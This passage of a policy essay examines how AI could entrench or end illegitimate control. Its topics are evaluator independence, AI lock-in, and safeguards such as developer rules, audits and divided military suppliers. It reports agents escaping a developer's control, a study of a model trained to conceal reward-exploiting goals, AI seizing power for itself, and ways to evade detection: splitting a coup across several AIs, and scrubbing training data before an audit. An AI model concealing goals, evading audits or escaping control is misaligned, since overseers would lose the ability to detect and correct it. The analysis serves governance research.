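The Hugging Face attack showed that a developer could lose control of its agents, but it injured nobody and did little economic damage. The forecast of a swarm that seizes the internet is Amodei's judgement. His other concern has more support. In July, employees of AI companies had published an open letter asking governments to pace AI. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but were less sure about other parts of the letter's case.

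The proposed remedy is also modest compared with the danger Amodei describes. He wants to slow development without halting it, and Mowshowitz thinks he should ask for more. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes leaving research alone and testing new models before release, as regulators do with medicines. That would protect customers, but the Hugging Face agents came mostly from a model OpenAI hadn't released.

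#### Whether outsiders could check

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power only because the law puts them there. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and argues that if they earned a fifth as much as the company employees working beside them, many would soon apply for jobs at the company. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

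Negotiations in October partly supported his concern. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had promised publication "without editorial control". Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. But it kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it removed only confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose major cuts. Both companies also chose their own evaluators, so their acceptance is closer to the 57% row of the table than to the 80% row.

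The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also questions METR's independence. It says part of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. These ties are a good reason for someone other than Anthropic to appoint evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings are biased.

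A speed limit would be harder to check than a safety report. The New Indian Express points out that the 1963 nuclear test ban left out underground tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Similarly, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference in companies that admit them, but China would also have to allow them in. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that anyone can even measure where the frontier is.

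#### Whether they would end, and who would gain

Anthropic's training delay has a target date, though the company says it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The waiting period would end separately for each model, but a qualified agency could extend it. The evaluators would be permanent. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei says much about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. Congress could partly address this objection by making the agency's powers expire unless Congress renewed them.

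The proposals would probably benefit Anthropic in some ways. If every developer had to slow down, those already ahead could more easily stay ahead, and large companies can afford compliance costs that might ruin a newcomer. But Amodei wants the rules to cover frontier developers, so a small company would face them only if it came close to building the strongest models. The speed limit might even help slower rivals catch up, because it applies to models that advance the frontier.

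Letting competitors coordinate carries the greatest risk of abuse. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". OpenAI's Sam Altman said developers needn't wait for an exemption to start work on safety. But Holland & Knight confirms a real legal risk, since a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a conspiracy to restrict output. A narrow exemption that covered safety limits, excluded prices and let officials attend the meetings would meet much of the need and leave less room for a cartel.

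Some of the critics have interests of their own. Sacks invests in technology companies, Le Pogam runs one, and Trump has promised voters that America will win the AI race. These interests don't make them wrong about capture, just as Anthropic's gains don't make Amodei wrong about the danger. Amodei's conduct so far is consistent with both believing his warnings and wanting his company to stay ahead. His support for a law letting officials choose the evaluators and block Anthropic's models would be much stronger evidence of public spirit than another delay the company can end when it likes.

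## What could limit or end entrenched control

Even entrenched control has ended when a successor changed course, insiders turned on the ruler, the money ran out, a foreign army won or the public revolted. AI could make some of these events less likely and others more likely.

### How past regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession largely decides how long a totalitarian regime (one that tries to control nearly every part of life) can last. In excerpts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" (Econlib, 2005), he notes that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. According to 80,000 Hours, Caplan gives an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if he had made himself immortal. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who hopes to extend his own life, disagrees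 with Caplan.

A dictator's death rarely brings down the regime. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz counted 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014, and the regime survived in 92% of cases. But a surviving regime can change its policies a great deal, as happened after the deaths of Stalin and Mao.

AI officials trained on a ruler's views could go on applying them after he died. He would also avoid the danger of naming an heir, who might try to take power early. But somebody would inherit the authority to retrain the AI or switch it off, and that person could change course, as Deng did after Mao. A ruler could prevent this only by building a system that nobody could change, which means he couldn't correct it either.

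AI could protect a ruler from splits among insiders by watching them and doing some of their jobs. But if only six people can change the AI's instructions, any one of them might be able to stop the government or take it over.

Economic failure threatens a ruler when he can no longer pay his supporters. Low oil prices in the 1980s left the Soviet Union short of foreign currency, which helped push Mikhail Gorbachev into reforms that divided the Communist Party. Income from AI could protect a ruler against a fall in tax revenue. But AI chips go out of date within a few years, so a ruler who can't make his own would be vulnerable to sanctions.

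Foreign rivals can defeat a regime in war, as they defeated Hitler's, and Caplan argues that they also weaken it in peacetime. A regime needs contact with the outside world to keep up with its rivals, and that contact shows its future leaders that people elsewhere live better. AI that produced new technology at home could let a regime close its borders without falling behind.

A world government would have no rivals, and Caplan considers any movement towards one the great political danger. On Econlib (2008), he warned that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could be preparing the way for totalitarianism. Tim Worstall, commenting on the 2005 post, gave ancient Egypt as an example of how long a state can last when its people have nothing to compare it with. Another reader replied that a world despot would lack the foreign enemy that dictators usually use to justify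 their powers.

Popular revolts often succeed because soldiers refuse to suppress them. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) that 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. They attribute this partly to nonviolent campaigns being better at winning over members of the security forces. If robots replaced those forces, protesters could not use shame or family ties to win them over. AI could help protesters organize, but mainly in countries where they can use a chatbot that the government doesn't control.

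### What very long-lasting control would require

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could make it technically possible for an institution to remain stable for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They do not claim that this is likely. The institution would store its goals as digital data and have AI systems pursue them. To keep the systems from drifting away from those goals, it could compare many copies, restart them from saved versions and have them check each other's decisions. It would also need enough economic and military power to defeat any challenger.

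Digitally stored goals are much easier to preserve than a human tradition. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goals, and each independently has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. If the institution compares the copies annually and corrects any that differs from the majority, the majority will be wrong in only about 0.03% of years. With five copies, that falls to about 0.001%. But copying also preserves any mistake in the original, and every copy of an AI model shares the flaws from its training.

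Control on this timescale depends on at least four assumptions:

- AI systems keep doing what their designers intended, even in situations nobody foresaw.
- One institution, or a stable alliance, has power that nobody inside or outside it can challenge.
- The people who set it up agree on its goals and want to make them permanent.
- No accident or natural disaster destroys the machines faster than they can repair themselves.

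To last a thousand years, a regime would have to remove nearly every cause of collapse. Suppose it faces five independent threats, each with a 0.4% chance of ending it in any year. Its total risk is then about 2% a year, and its chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion. If AI removes four of the threats, that chance is still less than 2%. For an even chance, the total risk would have to fall below 0.07% a year. An incumbent could use AI to stay in power for several decades without reducing the risk that far, and that would be long enough to harm everyone who lived under him.

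Estimates of the likelihood of permanent control are little more than guesses. Caplan, writing on Econlib, gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on a calculation it calls highly simplified. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* tentatively considers it fairly likely that, within our lifetimes, AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power or a similar event will have extremely lasting effects. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, calls his own main treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy".

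### How AI could turn against its owners

Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with an unusual amount of power. A reader commenting on Forethought's work on AI-enabled coups points out that a plotter couldn't easily use people to control his AI, because most people would oppose his plans. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power for itself. OpenAI has thousands of staff and still lost control of its agents in July 2026, so a plotter with a handful of trusted engineers would probably do worse. This risk should deter a fairly secure ruler, but one who expects to lose office anyway may accept it.

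In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of AI. He thinks the law can't classify what autonomous AI does as legal or illegal, because an AI system isn't a legal person and doesn't respond to punishment. But courts already hold people responsible for harm done by their dogs and factories, which aren't legal persons either. It is harder to determine who is responsible when many companies and agencies contributed to a system.

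Dependence on suppliers may be a more immediate danger. Veitch writes that AI becomes harder to withdraw as governments build it into basic services. He quotes a 2021 statement by the chief technology officer of Palantir, an American data company, that the company's mission was to become the "US government's central operating system". A ruler who can't run his tax office, hospitals and army without one supplier has given that supplier considerable leverage, even if its software does exactly what he wants.

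AI could also create organized opponents by taking professionals' jobs. Turchin argues in *When A.I. Comes for the Elites* that poor and angry workers rarely bring down a government until members of the elite organize them. He calls these leaders counter-elites. Many come from what he terms elite overproduction, when far more people want high positions than can have them. Small Wars Journal (2025) applies his ideas to advanced AI and explains that frustrated elites are dangerous because they have contacts in the armed forces, government and business.

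Turchin worries most about lawyers, a profession that produced Robespierre, Lenin and Castro. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries for law graduates split into two groups between 1990 and 2000. In 2020, about a quarter of reported salaries were near $190,000, about half were near $60,000, and very few in between. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and expects those who lose out, many with large student debts, to be ideal recruits for radical groups.

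Mounk, in *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, calls Turchin's explanation of American instability conceptually confused and empirically false. The prediction about lawyers had not come true by the middle of the decade. According to the National Association for Law Placement, about 93% of Americans who graduated from law school in 2024 found work within roughly ten months, a record. Turchin accepted, in reply to a reader, that the number of Americans in the age group most prone to unrest was already falling, although he considers other causes more important.

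If Turchin is broadly right, the order in which AI replaces people matters a great deal. AI has so far advanced faster in mental work than in physical work, so it could put lawyers and analysts out of work while a ruler still needs human soldiers. Those professionals would then have a grievance, and they could appeal to the soldiers. The ruler could respond by giving the professionals government jobs, a possible remedy that Turchin lists.

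### Safeguards and their weak points

People who want to prevent entrenched control have proposed safeguards that deal with different parts of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | Who enforces it | How an incumbent could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules against helping with illegal seizures of power | AI that obeys a leader whatever he orders | The developer | Demand a version without the rules |
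| Audits for concealed loyalties | AI that secretly serves someone else | Outside auditors and regulators | Choose friendly auditors or limit what they see |
| Several independent military suppliers | One company's flaw or hidden loyalty spreading through the whole army | The defence ministry and the legislature | Exclude suppliers that object to his orders |
| Legislative oversight | Secret use of AI by the government | Committees that control budgets | Classify the work or rely on a loyal majority |
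| Shared access | One group having much stronger AI than everyone else | Regulators, or developers through contracts | Give other people a weaker or later version |
| Competition policy | A few companies controlling AI | Competition agencies and courts | Prosecute disloyal companies and spare loyal ones |
| Broad ownership of AI capital | Citizens losing income and influence along with their jobs | Courts, and citizens who vote their shares | Cut the payments or take away the votes |

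### Developers' rules on seizures of power

Anthropic's constitution for Claude goes further than a general instruction to obey the law by absolutely forbidding Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude has to judge whether someone is gaining power fairly, openly and in a way that others can still check. Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate power grab even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Claude models for general use, and it says some specialized models don't fully fit it. These rules may therefore not apply to the specialized model that a government planning a coup would probably want.

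Since September 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has ruled out using them for mass surveillance or to weaken people's participation in civic life. It also bars models from acting as self-appointed enforcers of law or morality, for instance by reporting users on their own initiative. This prevents a model from accusing innocent people, but it also means a model that refuses to help with a coup might not warn anyone.

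A plotter can also hide his purpose by dividing the work among several AI systems. He might ask one to move two battalions, another to draft an emergency decree and a third to plan repairs at a television station. Each request could be a normal part of governing. Somebody would have to see all three requests to recognize the plot, but a system that could read every official's instructions would itself be a powerful tool for whoever controlled it.

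### Audits for concealed loyalties

An experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic suggests that auditors can find an AI model's hidden goal if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they trained a model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only talk to it failed. Someone who secretly gave a model such a goal could make it harder to find by removing the evidence from the training data before the audit.

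Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California and New York already had laws on these developers, but neither state requires annual audits by an independent third party. The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and protects whistleblowers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

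The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or within 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says auditors must have relevant expertise and no financial conflicts of interest. They must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report, and send both to the state.

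Other parts of the law could help officials notice a problem inside a company. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as Wilson Sonsini notes, so citizens can't sue if he ignores a violation.

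None of this guarantees that anyone will look for concealed loyalties. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a developer's safety framework as its procedures for managing catastrophic risks. In California's 2025 law, which Illinois used as a model, a catastrophic risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A bloodless coup by a president using obedient AI wouldn't meet that definition.

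California's newer laws regulate AI auditors but don't require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will approve "independent verification organizations", which are expert auditors of AI systems. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer can pay one of these organizations for an assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result. The state can suspend an auditor over a conflict of interest. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive.

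Under SB 813, AI developers can choose whether to hire an approved auditor, according to a statement from the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the law. A developer that hires one can cite the audit if someone sues it over harm from its AI, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives careful companies some reason to take part, but a company with something to hide can decline to be audited.

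A federal law could extend or override these state laws. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. But in a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, lists loss of control and harmful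 manipulation among the risks to assess. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves out many of the systems a government could use to seize power.

### Dividing control of military AI

Buying from several companies can reduce or increase the danger of a hidden loyalty. Suppose each supplier independently has a 5% chance of having sold the army a compromised AI system. If one company supplies everything, there is a 5% chance that someone secretly controls the whole army. If four companies each supply a quarter of it, the chance that at least two are compromised is 1.4%, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 18.5%.

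Dividing an AI army among four suppliers is safer only if the rest of the army can stop one supplier's share from turning disloyal. The government would have to spread each company's systems around the country, so that no single supplier guarded the capital, and make sure one company's machines could resist another's. Using four companies achieves little if they all build on the same underlying model, and it does nothing to stop a president whom all four systems obey.

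Legislators could address that problem by specifying in law whose orders military AI must refuse, and by withholding funding until independent experts have tested it. They would need staff with the technical knowledge and security clearance to check this. Even then, the people they oversee may have better tools. In 2014 the CIA admitted that its employees had improperly searched computers used by Senate staff who were investigating the agency. Suppliers can also benefit from secrecy. Veitch cites a European Commission adviser who warns that trade-secret law often prevents the public from scrutinizing the surveillance systems that governments buy.

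### Spreading access and ownership

If courts, legislatures and opposition parties had the same AI as the government, they could check the government's claims and find weaknesses in its plans. This wouldn't require releasing the weights to everyone, because they could use the AI on a developer's servers, where the developer could still block dangerous requests. The arrangement would have to guarantee equal access in an emergency too, because a six-month delay during a disputed election would be as bad as no access.

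Competition law can prevent mergers and stop large companies from shutting out smaller ones, but it may be too slow for AI. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had broken the law and decided on remedies in September 2025. If an AI developer gained a comparable advantage, it might develop several new generations of models before a court ordered any remedies.

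Broad ownership addresses the risk that people who no longer earn wages will lose their influence over companies and governments. Alaska has invested part of its oil income in a public fund and paid residents an annual dividend since 1982. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the veto the following year. Residents have no shares they can vote, so they depend on politicians to continue the payments.

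Giving people actual shares wouldn't necessarily solve this. In the early 1990s, Russia distributed vouchers that almost every citizen could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group of businessmen ended up owning much of the country's industry. A law could forbid citizens from selling their AI shares, or let them sell the income from them but not the voting rights. Neither rule would help much if the government could ignore the shareholders.

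### Whether powerful actors should accept limits now

Most powerful people have reason to want these safeguards if they don't know who will end up in control. A reader commenting on Forethought's work notes that only one person or a small group could succeed in taking power, so anyone who tries has a tiny chance of winning. Agreeing on limits that protect everyone from whoever wins would be safer.

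Suppose ten leaders could each keep a share of power worth 10, or compete for total control, worth 100. The contest has a 20% chance of ending in a disaster, such as a war or an AI that nobody controls, that leaves everyone with nothing. If the leaders are equally strong, competing is worth 8 to each (0.1 × 0.8 × 100), less than the 10 they could keep, so they should all accept limits.

The agreement fails if one leader is clearly ahead. If he has a 30% chance of winning when there is no disaster, competing is worth 24 to him. Overconfidence could have the same effect. If each of the ten leaders believes he has a 20% chance, competing seems worth 16 to each of them, and they all refuse limits even though their estimates can't all be right.

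A lot therefore depends on how much they value total control. A company founder who is already rich and influential may gain little from ruling everyone else. If he values total control at 30 instead of 100, competing is worth 7.2 to him even when he is the front-runner, and he should accept limits. The argument works for people who mainly want comfort and security, but much less well for someone who wants to decide humanity's future himself.

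Fear can also lead powerful people to support the wrong safeguards. Another comment on Forethought's work suggests that leaders who worry about a coup might install their own allies to supervise AI companies, or speed up the race with China. Either would protect them from a rival without restraining their own side. Even leaders who prefer mutual limits might refuse them if they couldn't check that others were complying.

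Constitutional history offers some support for the argument. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Tom Ginsburg compared South Korea, Taiwan and Mongolia and argued that politicians who aren't sure of winning future elections create stronger courts as insurance in case they lose. When South Korean politicians negotiated a new constitution in 1987, no party could count on winning the presidency, and they agreed to create the Constitutional Court, which removed President Yoon in 2025. In Taiwan, where one party dominated for much longer, the court took more time to become assertive.

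The heads of AI companies and governments have a similar reason to accept limits, but only while none of them is sure of being ahead. Those who expect someone to have a decisive lead by 2028 would want binding rules before then, but Illinois's first compulsory audits don't begin until January 2028.
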